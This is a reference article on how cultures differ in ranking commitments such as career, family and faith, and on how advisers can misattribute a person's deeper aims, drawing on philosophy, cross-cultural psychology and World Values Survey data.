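# Cultural variation in which commitments count as a person's deeper aims

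## What is a deeper aim, and how does culture enter a challenge to someone's goal?

Friends, counsellors and now AI assistants sometimes challenge a person's goal by arguing that it gets in the way of something the person cares about more, rather than that the goal itself is bad. This argument depends on a claim about the person's priorities, which vary between people. Some put self-fulfilment first, while others prioritise duty to family, religious faith or the good of a community. These differences are partly cultural, if culture means the ways of acting, thinking and feeling that members of a group share. An adviser used to one set of priorities can mistakenly attribute them to someone who has different ones.

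Suppose an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. She decides to turn the offer down and stay, and an adviser objects, "But your own career is what you really care about." If she had decided to go, the adviser would have objected, "But your family is what you really care about," even though the job, the parents and everything the adviser knew about her were the same.

Her *stated goal* is what she says she intends to do, whether that is staying or going. A *deeper aim* is a commitment that she would, on reflection, let override a stated goal. "Deeper" means only that the commitment takes priority when the two conflict, so a deeper aim need not be hidden or noble. Nor is every strong feeling a deeper aim, since she may dread homesickness and still not let it decide whether she stays or goes.

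An *internal critique* challenges her goal by appealing to commitments she already holds, weighed as she weighs them. An *external critique* appeals to values she does not hold, or does not rank that way. The adviser's sentence about her family could be either. It is internal if she would agree, on reflection, that her parents' care matters more to her than the job. If she would not, it is external, and the adviser is attributing his own ranking to her. If she has not told him what matters most to her, the aim he attributes to her is a *default guess*. Comparing the two versions helps to expose such a guess. An adviser who would readily challenge her for staying, but would only congratulate her for leaving, is assuming something about what people want most.

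### Reasons a person already has

Philosophers of social criticism already distinguish "internal" from "external" criticism. In *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique*, Kauppinen (2002) calls a criticism internal when it appeals to the commitments of the people it addresses, and external when it appeals to the critic's standards, whether or not those people share them. He thinks internal criticism has two advantages. It avoids the suspicion that the standard merely reflects the critic's own history, and it is more likely to change what people do, because they already have some motivation to meet the standard. People can respond "so what?" to a critic who offers only the norms of his own group.

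*The Limits of Immanent Critique* (Fraser, 2023) gives two eighteenth-century examples. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that educated women would make better wives and more sensible mothers, appealing to standards her readers already accepted. Olympe de Gouges argued that women were men's equals, which asked her readers to adopt a new standard. That did not make her a worse critic. External critique like hers can be correct, and it can be honest when the critic admits that it is external. In the eldest child's case, the problem is that the adviser presents his objection as hers.

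Kauppinen's definition has to be made stricter when it is applied to a single person instead of a society. The eldest child very likely cares about both her career and her parents, so an adviser can appeal to a commitment she has and still misdescribe her by giving it more or less weight than she does. The stricter definition therefore includes the clause "weighed as that person weighs them".

The philosopher Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981) examines what it means to say that a person has a reason to act. On the internal reading, this statement is false unless the action would serve one of the person's motives. For Williams, these motives include habits of evaluation, patterns of emotion, personal loyalties and long-term projects, and they need not be selfish. On this account, the eldest child's loyalty to her parents has the same standing as her ambition, and there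 are no grounds for treating the ambition as her real self and the loyalty as an outside pressure.

Williams also notes that a person can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to. If the adviser had told the eldest child only that she has a reason to take the job and a reason to stay, both statements would probably be true, and neither would challenge her much. The word "really" turns a claim about what she cares about into a claim about how she ranks those things, and the adviser may have no evidence for the ranking.

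Williams illustrates the external kind with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reasoning from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim on learning this, so they cannot be making a claim about his existing motives. Williams suspects that people who talk this way are often making an "optimistic internal reason claim", in which they assume that the person must have the motive somewhere. His more everyday example is a patient who persistently denies any interest in his health, while others still think that "really at some level he must want to be well". They may be right about the patient, but the adviser's two sentences have the same structure with much less support.

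Williams argues that once the speaker drops the supposition about hidden motives, the suggestion that Owen is being irrational is "bluff". Philosophers still dispute his wider conclusion that the only real reasons are internal ones, but even someone who thinks the Wingraves named a good reason for joining the army has to grant that it was not one of Owen's reasons.

Some challenges to a person's goal only correct a factual mistake and don't require a theory of the person's priorities. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one with petrol, which he thinks is gin. Someone only has to tell him what is in the bottle. Similarly, if the eldest child believes that her new employer will fly her home every month, but the contract provides for one flight a year, the adviser can tell her so and let her work out how it affects her plan.

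The words "on reflection" in the definition of a deeper aim still pose a difficulty. Williams holds that deliberation can add or remove motives, partly by helping a person imagine what a choice would be like, and he finds no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. So there may be no settled fact about what the eldest child would choose after enough thought. An adviser who talks to her for an hour about her parents' loneliness may create the ranking he claims to have found.

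### Why an adviser has to guess

People who ask for help with a decision describe the decision and some of the circumstances, but they seldom say how they rank their commitments. The ranking may seem too obvious to mention, particularly if everyone around them shares it. They may never have needed one if, say, their career and family had not conflicted before. They may also be unable to state it. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared the values of employees across countries, writes in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that people acquire values so early in life that many stay unconscious. Outsiders have to infer them from how people act.

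This kind of inference is risky even with good evidence. Kauppinen distinguishes standards that people openly avow from those a critic has to reconstruct from signs such as a vague feeling of guilt. He is writing about societies, but the distinction also applies to individuals. If the eldest child said last year that she would never leave her parents alone, the adviser can remind her of it, but if he has only noticed that she looks guilty whenever the job comes up, he has to interpret that guilt. Fraser distinguishes people who treat a principle as a reason in itself from people who comply only to avoid sanctions or giving offence. The eldest child's guilt about leaving might come from a commitment to her parents, or mostly from fear of what the aunts will say.

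The philosopher Valerie Tiberius considers this problem from the helper's side in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (2014). She argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person succeeds by the standards of their own values, provided that those values suit them and can be realised together. She calls the values that are more important or central to the person "core" values, and treats this as a matter of degree. A helper has to find out what these values are and can easily be wrong. A reviewer of Tiberius's later book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that this difficulty arises for any conception of well-being.

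Tiberius advises the helper to learn more about the person, to go carefully, and meanwhile to start from what almost everyone values, such as health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work. This is a sensible default guess for many purposes, since a helper who relieves someone's pain or poverty will rarely have misread her aims. But family and meaningful work are both on the list. The adviser already knows that the eldest child probably cares about both, and he can't learn from the list which she would give up for the other.

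He also shouldn't assume that she has to give one up. Tiberius describes a man called Bob whose main values are work and family. Bob may well do better by partly achieving both than by sacrificing one for the other, since working all the time brings diminishing returns and harms other things he values, such as his health. Someone like Bob may have no single answer to the question of what he really cares about.

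Another of her cases shows how a bad guess can do harm. Joe is a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. Tiberius admits that, as his friend, she would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church. But she recognizes that Joe may be unable to shake the belief that living as a gay man would damn him, or may not care very much about romantic relationships. Her advice might also reveal that she has no understanding of his religious identity, so that he loses confidence in one of the few people he can talk to. She concludes that it is hard to know what to do for Joe, not that a friend should keep quiet.

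### Four ways to get an aim wrong

An attributed aim can miss in at least four ways. The division is this reference's own working tool and not an established typology.

- The person does not hold the aim. The adviser warns the eldest child that she is throwing away her vocation, when she has only ever worked for the pay.
- The person holds the aim but ranks it lower. She would love the job abroad, and her parents' care still comes first for her.
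- The person means something else by the same word. She says that she wants "success" and means that the household has cleared its debts and put her brother through college, while the adviser hears a promotion.
- The person holds the aim as a member of a "we". She and her parents settled together that the family should send someone abroad, so a question about what she wants apart from them leaves out the party that made the decision.

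The "we" case differs from ranking her family's good above her own, because she may not be comparing the two. She may instead be asking what is best for "us". Psychologists call this way of understanding oneself interdependent self-construal.

Each of the four mistakes calls for a different question. "Do you care about your career?" will show whether the person holds that aim, but not how she ranks it, because anyone who holds it will say yes. To learn the rank, the adviser has to ask about a conflict, such as whether she would regret missing these years with her parents more than missing this job. To learn what she means by success, he has to ask what it would look like. If the aim belongs to a "we", the singular "you" may be the wrong word to use, and he would do better to ask who is deciding.

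Culture can affect which aims people take up, how they rank them, what they mean by a word like "success" and who takes part in a decision. It can also affect what an adviser assumes without checking. The resulting mistakes can favour either career or family. An adviser who has heard that families come first where the eldest child grew up may tell her so when she decides to leave, and he may be as wrong as one who assumes that her career comes first. Researchers have begun to study which aims AI systems tend to favour when they guess.

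### A country's average and a person

*Individualism* and *collectivism* describe whether a society gives priority to individuals or to groups. In everyday speech, people also use the words to infer what a person wants from the society she comes from ("she comes from a collectivist culture, so she'll want to stay"), a mistake that researchers have warned about for decades.

The warning follows from how Hofstede built his scores. The cultural psychologists Oyserman and Uskul (2008) trace the modern use of "individualism" to his work in the 1970s, when he collected employees' ratings of workplace values, averaged them by country and looked for the dimensions along which the averages varied. Hofstede recalls that, as a trained psychologist, he first tried to analyse the answers person by person. After a long struggle, he found that they made much more sense when he compared country averages.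 His individualism dimension therefore describes how countries differ, and applying it to the individuals within them is what sociologists call the *ecological fallacy*.

The fallacy involves more than forgetting that people vary. Hofstede notes that when the answers to two questions correlate across countries, they usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate negatively. This can happen even in a small invented example, in which two people in each of two countries rate from 0 to 10 how much it matters to them to send their parents money and how much it matters to live near them.

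| | Sending money | Living near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A, sibling abroad | 9 | 5 |
| Country A, sibling at home | 5 | 9 |
| Country A, average | 7 | 7 |
| Country B, sibling abroad | 5 | 1 |
| Country B, sibling at home | 1 | 5 |
| Country B, average | 3 | 3 |

Country A has higher average scores than Country B on both concerns, so the two rise together when countries are compared. Within each country, however, the sibling who cares more about sending money cares less about living near. Across all four people, the correlation is exactly zero. "Family-mindedness" is therefore a fair summary of how A differs from B, but it doesn't help distinguish one sibling from the other. Nobody in Country A has the country's average scores of 7 and 7. Hofstede's explanation for such reversals is that the individuals in a society often supplement each other, as these siblings do when one earns and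 the other looks after the parents.

There is also ordinary variation within a country. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his website, acknowledges that there can be quite a bit of it and compares the world maps of his scores to rough climate maps. The scores can help form general expectations about a country, but they are less useful for judging what a particular person there is like.

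Suppose an eldest child asks an adviser whether to take a job abroad, and he learns that her country has a low individualism score. The score describes the country as a whole. It may give him a reason to ask about her parents before he discusses her career, but it doesn't justify telling her what she cares about most. If, hypothetically, seven in ten people in her country would put their parents before a job abroad, an adviser who assumed this of everyone there would be wrong about three in ten. He could be wrong more often about the people who consult him, because someone who is comfortable with the local priorities has less need to ask an outsider whether to leave.

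## Do cultures differ in how people understand the self?

An eldest child who considers a job abroad by asking what is best for "us" is thinking of herself partly through her family. Much of psychologists' vocabulary for this comes from Markus and Kitayama's *Culture and the Self* (1991). They argued that psychology had based its account of human nature on one picture of the self, as a separate individual who acts mainly on inner traits, abilities and values. In their view, this picture fits many Western societies better than most others.

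People with what Markus and Kitayama called an *independent self-construal* understand themselves mainly through their own traits, preferences and choices. People with an *interdependent self-construal* understand themselves mainly through their relationships, roles and group memberships, and are guided by what the others in a relationship seem to think, feel and expect. Markus and Kitayama drew each self as a large circle surrounded by smaller ones for mother, father, friends and co-workers. They placed the most important features of the independent self in the part of the large circle that no other circle touches, and those of the interdependent self where the circles overlap.

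Independent and interdependent people both need others and have opinions of their own. The independent person looks to others for comparison and confirmation. The interdependent person withholds her opinions when they would disturb a relationship. This takes a good deal of self-control, so her silence doesn't mean she lacks a will of her own. Japanese parents value *sunao*, an open-hearted cooperativeness, in their children. According to an account that Markus and Kitayama cite, a child who is sunao does not give up her autonomy by cooperating.

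They illustrate the difference with an invented lunch. An American host asks his friend Tom what he wants in his sandwich, and Tom chooses turkey. A visitor from Japan might not know how to answer, because he expects a considerate host to remember that he likes turkey and serve it. The story is rather neat, but it suggests that asking people what they want may not solve the problem of guessing wrong. An adviser who asks the eldest child "What do you want?" assumes that it is her job to state a preference. If she hesitates, he shouldn't conclude that she has no view.

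### Motivation, emotion and self-esteem

Markus and Kitayama expected the two self-construals to produce different motives, even for the same behaviour. The independent person's tasks are to be unique, express herself and pursue her own goals, while the interdependent person's are to belong, take her proper place and help others reach their goals. Two students may therefore work equally hard for a place at a good university, one to prove her ability and the other to raise her family's standing. Markus and Kitayama cite a 1974 study by Yu in which people with stronger achievement motivation tended to score higher on filial piety, meaning the care, respect and obedience that Confucian societies in particular expect children to give their parents.

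Sometimes, they write, another person's goals become so prominent in someone's mind that she experiences them as her own. In other cases her goals stay distinct, and she works for other people's goals on the understanding that they will look after hers. She does this for an in-group, such as her family or close colleagues, and may treat outsiders quite differently, so interdependence in this sense is not the same as selflessness.

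The theory separates emotions that refer to one's own needs, goals and abilities, such as anger, frustration and pride, from those that refer to someone else, such as sympathy, shame and a sense of closeness. Independent people should express the first kind more often, and perhaps feel it more often, while interdependent people should be more practised in the second. Markus and Kitayama tested this on Japanese respondents, who reported how often they felt 15 emotions and answered eight questions about each self-construal. Those with a more independent self-construal reported more pride and anger. Those with a more interdependent one reported more of the feelings that refer to others, both pleasant and unpleasant.

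The usual sources of guilt may differ too. In a study by Stipek, Weiner and Li, American respondents most often named breaking a law or a moral principle as a source of guilt, while Chinese respondents most often named hurting someone psychologically.

The theory also distinguishes two sources of self-esteem. An independent person feels good about herself when she expresses and confirms her inner qualities, and an interdependent person when she adjusts to others, restrains herself and maintains harmony. Markus and Kitayama asked university students what proportion of their fellow students surpassed them in various abilities and traits. The Americans answered 30 per cent on average, which means they overrated themselves as a group, and the Japanese answered about 50 per cent. In another study, of Japanese schoolchildren, seven- and eight-year-olds believed a boy who boasted about his athletic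 ability and rated him above a modest one, while ten- and eleven-year-olds thought the modest boy was the better athlete. Markus and Kitayama concede that some of the adult modesty may be good manners rather than sincere self-assessment.

They say the independent picture may best describe white, middle-class American men of Western European descent, and they point to Quakers and small towns as places where Americans value interdependence. They add in a footnote that nobody can work out a particular person's view of herself from these cultural patterns, because gender, religion, class and her own history also shape it. They are less careful about geography, extending the interdependent self from Japan to other Asian cultures and then to Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe, for which they had far less evidence.

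### Does the difference show up when researchers measure it?

The theory appeared before psychologists had a good way of measuring self-construal. Theodore Singelis published the best-known questionnaire in 1994. It has 24 statements, some about independence and some about interdependence, and the two sets are scored separately, so a person can score high on both or low on both. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues adapted some of its items in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy* (2016). In their wording, one independent item is "I prefer to be direct and forthright when discussing with people", and two interdependent items are "It is important to maintain harmony within my group" and "I will sacrifice my self-interest for the benefit of my group". The eldest child might agree with all three if she speaks her mind at work and gives way at home.

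In *Culture and self* (1999), the psychologist David Matsumoto reviewed the evidence for Markus and Kitayama's theory and concluded that it severely challenged the theory. According to the theory, a culture shapes people's self-construals, which then shape how they think, feel and act. Matsumoto first objected, on logical grounds, that the studies Markus and Kitayama cited mostly compared people from two countries on some outcome, such as how they described themselves, and assumed the steps in between. A proper test would also have to measure the culture and the self-construals, show that both differ between the groups as predicted, and show that the self-construals account for the outcome.

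Matsumoto slightly overstates the case in saying that every study they cited has this flaw. The study of 15 emotions did measure self-construals and linked them to feelings within a single country. But it could not show that Japanese and American self-construals differ, the link Matsumoto found weakest.

He knew of 18 studies that had tested whether Americans are more individualist and Japanese people more collectivist, and 17 of them gave little or no support to the idea. The exception was Hofstede's, which drew on the employees of one multinational company. Results from Singelis's questionnaire were no better. In Hawaii, Asian Americans were more interdependent and white Americans more independent. But when researchers compared the United States with Japan, one study found Americans more interdependent, another found Japanese people more independent, and two found Americans more independent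 but no difference in interdependence. The study that came closest to a full test, by Gudykunst and colleagues, covered the United States, Japan, Korea and Australia. Communication styles differed between the countries, but self-construals did not differ in the predicted direction, so they could not explain the differences in communication.

Vignoles and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that comparisons of East and West using the common questionnaires have repeatedly failed to show the expected differences. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier published one in 2002, and Levine and colleagues published the other in 2003.

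These failures have several possible explanations. Japan may have become less collectivist. Most of the participants were students, and Matsumoto had found Japanese students to be less collectivist than working adults over 40, although a comparison made at one time can't separate a change in the country from the effects of growing older. The theory may also be wrong, or the questionnaires may be too poor for a null result to be much evidence either way.

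Kitayama and several colleagues took the last view in 2009 and suggested that questionnaires might not be able to capture the difference at all. They gave students in four countries five tasks meant to measure independence indirectly. The Americans came out as most independent and the Japanese as most interdependent, with two European groups in between. But a student who looked independent on one task was no more likely to look independent on another. The researchers concluded that independence and interdependence describe cultural settings, which reward one or the other, rather than kinds of people. If they are right, it makes little sense for an adviser to label the eldest child "an interdependent person" and reason from there.

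### Seven dimensions instead of two

Vignoles and colleagues also used a questionnaire, but they redesigned it. They thought earlier ones had a basic fault, in that agreeing with nearly any statement raised a person's score. Some people tend to agree with whatever statements they are given, and this tendency varies between countries. On Singelis's scale, such people score high on both independence and interdependence, so the two can look unrelated even if they are partly opposites.

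In one study, 2,924 adolescents in 16 countries responded to 62 statements about themselves, many of them new and written as reversals of old ones. Their answers sorted into seven dimensions, nearly all with recognisable independent and interdependent ends. The dimensions accounted for only 28 per cent of the variation, so they leave out a lot of what the adolescents said about themselves.

In the main test, 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries rated a shorter set of statements. Some countries had more than one group. The researchers sampled Baptists and Orthodox Christians separately in Georgia, for example, and the Damara and the Owambo in Namibia. They asked people how well each statement described them, rather than whether they agreed with it, and encouraged them to compare the statements with one another. This was meant to keep people from judging themselves against those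 around them, since someone with very devoted neighbours may rate her own devotion as ordinary.

| Area of life | Independent end | Interdependent end | What the contrast is about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the self | Difference | Similarity | Enjoying being unlike other people, or finding it uncomfortable |
| Experiencing the self | Self-containment | Connection to others | Keeping one's happiness apart from the family's, or feeling a relative's sadness as one's own |
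| Making decisions | Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | Doing what one wants without the family's influence, or always asking their advice first |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others | Relying on oneself, or preferring to ask for help |
| Moving between contexts | Consistency | Variability | Behaving the same way in all company, or differently with different people |
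| Communicating with others | Self-expression | Harmony | Saying what one thinks even when it is awkward, or hiding one's feelings to fit in |
| Dealing with conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others | Valuing personal achievements above good relations with people who are close, or the reverse |

More of one end of a row means less of the other, but people can freely combine ends from different rows. For example, the eldest child may ask her parents' advice about everything and still prefer to pay her own way.

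The seven dimensions described the answers much better than simpler schemes did. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the seven-dimension model scored .92, while models with one, two or three dimensions scored between .51 and .53. The comparison somewhat favours the larger model, because the researchers had selected the statements for how well they fitted the seven dimensions.

Cultures, like individuals, do not line up on a single scale from independent to interdependent. If they did, groups that scored high on one of the seven dimensions would score high on all of them, but almost half of the correlations between the dimensions were negative. Groups that valued difference nearly always valued self-expression too (a correlation of .88), but groups with a strong sense of self-containment tended to be low on self-reliance (−.89).

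### How the regions combine them

Vignoles and colleagues sorted the 55 groups into six broad regions and compared each region with the average of all six. The last column of the table below gives each region's standardised difference from that average on self-interest versus commitment to others. Positive numbers indicate more self-interest. The differences are between groups, not individuals. Tendencies in brackets are statistically weaker.

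| Region | Leans independent on | Leans interdependent on | Self-interest (+) or commitment (−) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western | difference, self-expression, self-direction | commitment to others | −1.01 |
| Eastern European | (self-reliance) | commitment to others | −0.54 |
| Southern and Eastern Asian | none | similarity, harmony, variability (dependence on others, commitment to others) | −0.42 |
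| Middle Eastern | self-reliance (consistency) | connection to others, harmony | −0.29 |
| Latin American | difference, self-expression, consistency, self-interest | none | +0.62 |
| Sub-Saharan African | self-interest, self-containment | similarity, dependence on others | +1.64 |

The Asian samples come closest to the pattern Markus and Kitayama described. The Latin American samples are furthest from it, leaning towards independence at least as much as the Western samples on six of the seven dimensions. The researchers suggest that a long history of voluntary settlement may explain this. The Middle Eastern samples combined toughness and self-reliance with close ties. The researchers connect this pattern with descriptions of "honour cultures", in which people pay careful attention to how others will see their actions. People in the African samples depended on others for help but kept their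 happiness more separate from that of their families.

Regional averages hide as much variation as national ones do. The British samples did not share the Western emphasis on self-expression, and the Spanish, Italian and Icelandic samples did not share the emphasis on self-direction. Both Japanese samples were among the highest of all on self-direction and self-containment, which fits poorly with a theory that used Japan as its main example of interdependence. But they were also high on variability and on dependence on others, so they were not simply "Western". The region's Asian groups came from China, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Despite the region's name, the study had no sample from India or anywhere else on the subcontinent.

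The researchers recruited mostly through acquaintances, community groups and public places, so none of the samples represents a whole population. They began with 64 groups and discarded nine after finding duplicated answers that their collaborators could not satisfactorily explain. They were right to discard these groups, but the duplicates show how hard it is to supervise a survey this large.

### Self-interest against commitment to others

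Of the seven dimensions, self-interest versus commitment to others is the closest to the eldest child's dilemma. Contrary to the stereotype, the Western samples described themselves as the most committed to others, and the sub-Saharan African samples described themselves as the most self-interested. More individualist societies tended towards commitment (individualism and self-interest correlated at −.43), as did richer, healthier and better-educated ones. Religious heritage made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for development.

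Vignoles and colleagues interpret this as an adaptation to hardship. Where life is precarious, people may have to look after themselves, and it would be romantic to assume that the poor make up for what they lack through solidarity. They also note that writers since Durkheim have doubted that individualism makes people selfish. These data don't support an adviser in assuming that someone from an individualist country will put herself first, or that someone from a collectivist country won't.

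The evidence for this finding is still too limited to base a new stereotype on. The final scale measured this dimension with three statements. Two set personal achievement against good relations with close people, and the third concerned whether one's own success matters even if it disrupts friendships. The Ghanaian and Ugandan samples consisted of schoolteachers. A teacher in Kampala whose salary pays for her brothers' schooling might well rate her achievements above getting on with everyone, possibly for her family's sake. The three statements cannot distinguish her from a colleague who wants a promotion for herself. It is unknown whether such cases were common enough to affect the averages.

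Within cultural groups, people who made their own decisions tended to favour self-interest (a correlation of .44). Across groups, the relationship was weakly negative (−.24), a reversal of the kind Hofstede warned about. The more self-directed cultures leaned, if anything, towards commitment to others. Even the pattern within groups is not dependable, because the correlations between dimensions varied from group to group in size and sometimes in direction.

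### From self-understanding to priorities

Knowing how the eldest child sees herself would tell an adviser a good deal about how she is likely to approach the decision. If she feels closely connected to others, her mother's loneliness will hurt her as if it were her own. If she is receptive to influence, she will want to talk to her parents before she answers the employer. Both may be true of her, and she may still take the job because she and her parents agree that the family needs the money. These aspects of the self are only loosely related. Participants in the Middle Eastern samples had by far the strongest sense of connection to others, yet they were close to the average on self-interest versus commitment.

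Most of the statements do not show how people rank two concerns, because they do not make those concerns compete. Vignoles and colleagues did write two that came very close to the eldest child's case. One was about always putting the family first, even if that means sacrificing personal goals, and the other was about following personal goals that differ greatly from the family's. The researchers left both out of the final scale because they removed statements that fitted their intended dimension poorly or overlapped with another. That was sensible for building a clean measure of self-construal, but it left the scale with no statement about the eldest child's question. Surveys of life goals, in which people report what matters most to them, come closer.

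Even a direct answer needs careful interpretation. Markus and Kitayama describe a study by Iwao in which people judged how a father should respond when his daughter brings home a partner of another race. One option was to decide privately that he would never allow the marriage but tell the couple he was in favour of it. Forty-four per cent of the Japanese respondents thought this the best response, compared with 2 per cent of the Americans. When the eldest child says she is happy to stay at home, she may be reporting what matters most to her or protecting her parents' feelings, and the adviser can't tell which from her nationality.

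The seven dimensions also deal only with a person's relations to other people. Suppose the eldest child turned down the job and disappointed her parents to enter a convent. She would have put neither her achievements nor her close relationships first, and a scale that runs from one to the other cannot show that she put her faith first.

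## How far do life priorities differ between countries?

Surveys of life goals ask people more directly what they live for. One of the largest is the World Values Survey (2024), which began in 1981 and covers work, family, politics and religion. Its interviewers explain that people pursue different goals in life, then read out examples, including "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." Researchers have also used survey statements like this to score AI assistants' advice.

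### Making one's parents proud

The table shows how people in nine countries and territories responded in the survey's seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022. The figures are percentages of each sample.

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree or strongly disagree | No usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 84.0 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nigeria | 78.2 | 20.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Nicaragua | 43.5 | 54.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
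| United States | 29.7 | 49.9 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| Taiwan | 27.0 | 57.9 | 14.9 | 0.2 |
| Australia | 23.1 | 51.2 | 24.5 | 1.2 |
| Czechia | 14.1 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 3.5 |
| Macau | 11.1 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 5.3 | 52.3 | 21.4 | 20.9 |

Nearly everyone in the Egyptian, Nigerian and Nicaraguan samples agreed. The other six samples don't divide into East and West. Americans agreed more often than Japanese people (80 per cent compared with 58) and were over five times as likely to agree strongly. Part of the gap comes from the 20.1 per cent of the Japanese sample who said they didn't know. Among Japanese people who gave an opinion, 73 per cent agreed. Australians also agreed more often than people in Macau.

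China's answers to the same statement in 2007 look more like Japan's than Egypt's. In the World Values Survey, 14 per cent of Chinese respondents who gave an opinion agreed strongly and 59 per cent agreed. Here too, about a fifth of the sample said they didn't know.

These figures give little support to an adviser who expects Americans to put themselves first and East Asians to put their parents first. But the statement is also a poor guide to whether the eldest child should take the job abroad, because her parents might be proudest if she did. And agreeing that something is "one of my main goals" wouldn't show how she ranks it against her other goals.

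### Looking after them in old age

Another item in the same wave comes closer to her dilemma, because it concerns a duty that could keep her at home. The survey's catalogue labels it a child's duty to take care of an ill parent. *Family policy from a global perspective*, an article in the International Journal of Population Studies, reports the question as whether adult children have "the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". That is a heavier commitment than the label suggests, since someone could reject it and still fly home whenever a parent fell ill.

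| | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree or disagree strongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 62.0 | 36.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Iraq | 78.0 | 15.8 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Philippines | 32.1 | 51.3 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Russia | 48.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Taiwan | 21.3 | 53.3 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Chile | 23.7 | 41.1 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| South Korea | 9.5 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 9.8 |
| Germany | 10.5 | 37.2 | 15.1 | 36.2 |

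China, Taiwan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage, yet 98 per cent of respondents agreed in China, 75 per cent in Taiwan and 58 per cent in South Korea. A slightly smaller share of Koreans than Germans agreed strongly, but Koreans were much less likely to disagree, and nearly a third of them neither agreed nor disagreed.

Europe varies just as widely. Melissa Langsam Braunstein's *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, reports agreement of 93 per cent in Georgia, 76 in Italy, 73 in France, 35 in the United Kingdom, 25 in Denmark and 16 in the Netherlands. Her figures come from a map that a Twitter user made with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The map puts Russia at 84 per cent, whereas the counts in the table give 80, so small gaps between countries are weak evidence of real differences.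 The gap between Georgia and the Netherlands is far too large for such discrepancies to explain.

The same article reports that 63 per cent of Dutch adults have tried to make their parents proud, about four times as many as accept a duty to provide long-term care for them. A Dutch eldest child may care a lot about what her parents think of her without believing she has to nurse them.

One reason may be that someone else will provide the care. The sociologist Christian Smith told Braunstein that he saw no single cause, and pointed to religious history, family traditions and how far the welfare state reduces the need for children's care. According to the World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021), Japanese respondents also trust their families and consider them important but have a low sense of duty to provide long-term care for parents, perhaps because care services have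 expanded. If this explanation is right, a "no" to the survey question partly reflects the availability of local nursing homes. The eldest child might agree that children have no such duty where she grew up, but still refuse to leave if her own parents could not get a place in a nursing home.

### Can the percentages be compared?

The figures in both tables are raw counts of the people in each data file. According to the catalogue, they should not be treated as statistics about a population, because they lack the weights analysts use to correct for a sample with, say, too many city-dwellers or too few young men. Weighting would probably change most of the figures by a few points.

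Translation is harder to check, because a parent can be proud of a daughter's kindness, salary or reputation, and the nearest word in another language may favour one of these. People also differ in how readily they choose the strongest answer. In the first table, 84 per cent of Egyptians and 43.5 per cent of Nicaraguans strongly agreed, but the totals who either agreed or strongly agreed were 99 and 98 per cent. Either Egyptians hold this goal more intensely or they are more willing to say "strongly", and the survey data don't show which.

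People may also judge themselves against their neighbours, which Vignoles and colleagues tried to prevent in their questionnaire. Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. It can make comparisons between countries understate the real differences, or even reverse them. This might help explain why Americans seem keener than Japanese people to make their parents proud. It would not explain why Egyptians top the table, since their neighbours are presumably dutiful too. The effect is a reason to doubt any one comparison, but it doesn't show what the true figures would be.

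### Values that most countries rank alike

When people rate many values at once, researchers can study how they rank them. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire that asked people to rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers grouped most of these values into ten types and adjusted the averages so that if people in one country rated everything highly, they would not appear to value everything more.

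Their main evidence came from 13 national or regional samples of adults, chosen to be representative or nearly so. They then checked the results against data from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The table gives the order in the 13 samples and in two groups they examined more closely.

| Value type | What people who hold it seek | 13 samples | Singapore teachers | US students |
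| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 5 | 4 |
| Universalism | Justice and the welfare of everyone | 2= | 4 | 7 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 or 7 | 2 |
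| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Keeping a group's customs and beliefs | 9 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten ratings with the average ratings of the other samples. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern. The correlations averaged .92 and ranged from .80 in Chile to .97 among white South Africans. The average was .90 for teachers and .91 for students.

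This striking agreement can hide real differences. The correlation is based on only ten numbers, so a shared belief that kindness to close people matters a lot and power matters very little is enough to produce much of it. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at .93, but the two groups still differed reliably on eight of the ten types. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students cared more about pleasure and achievement.

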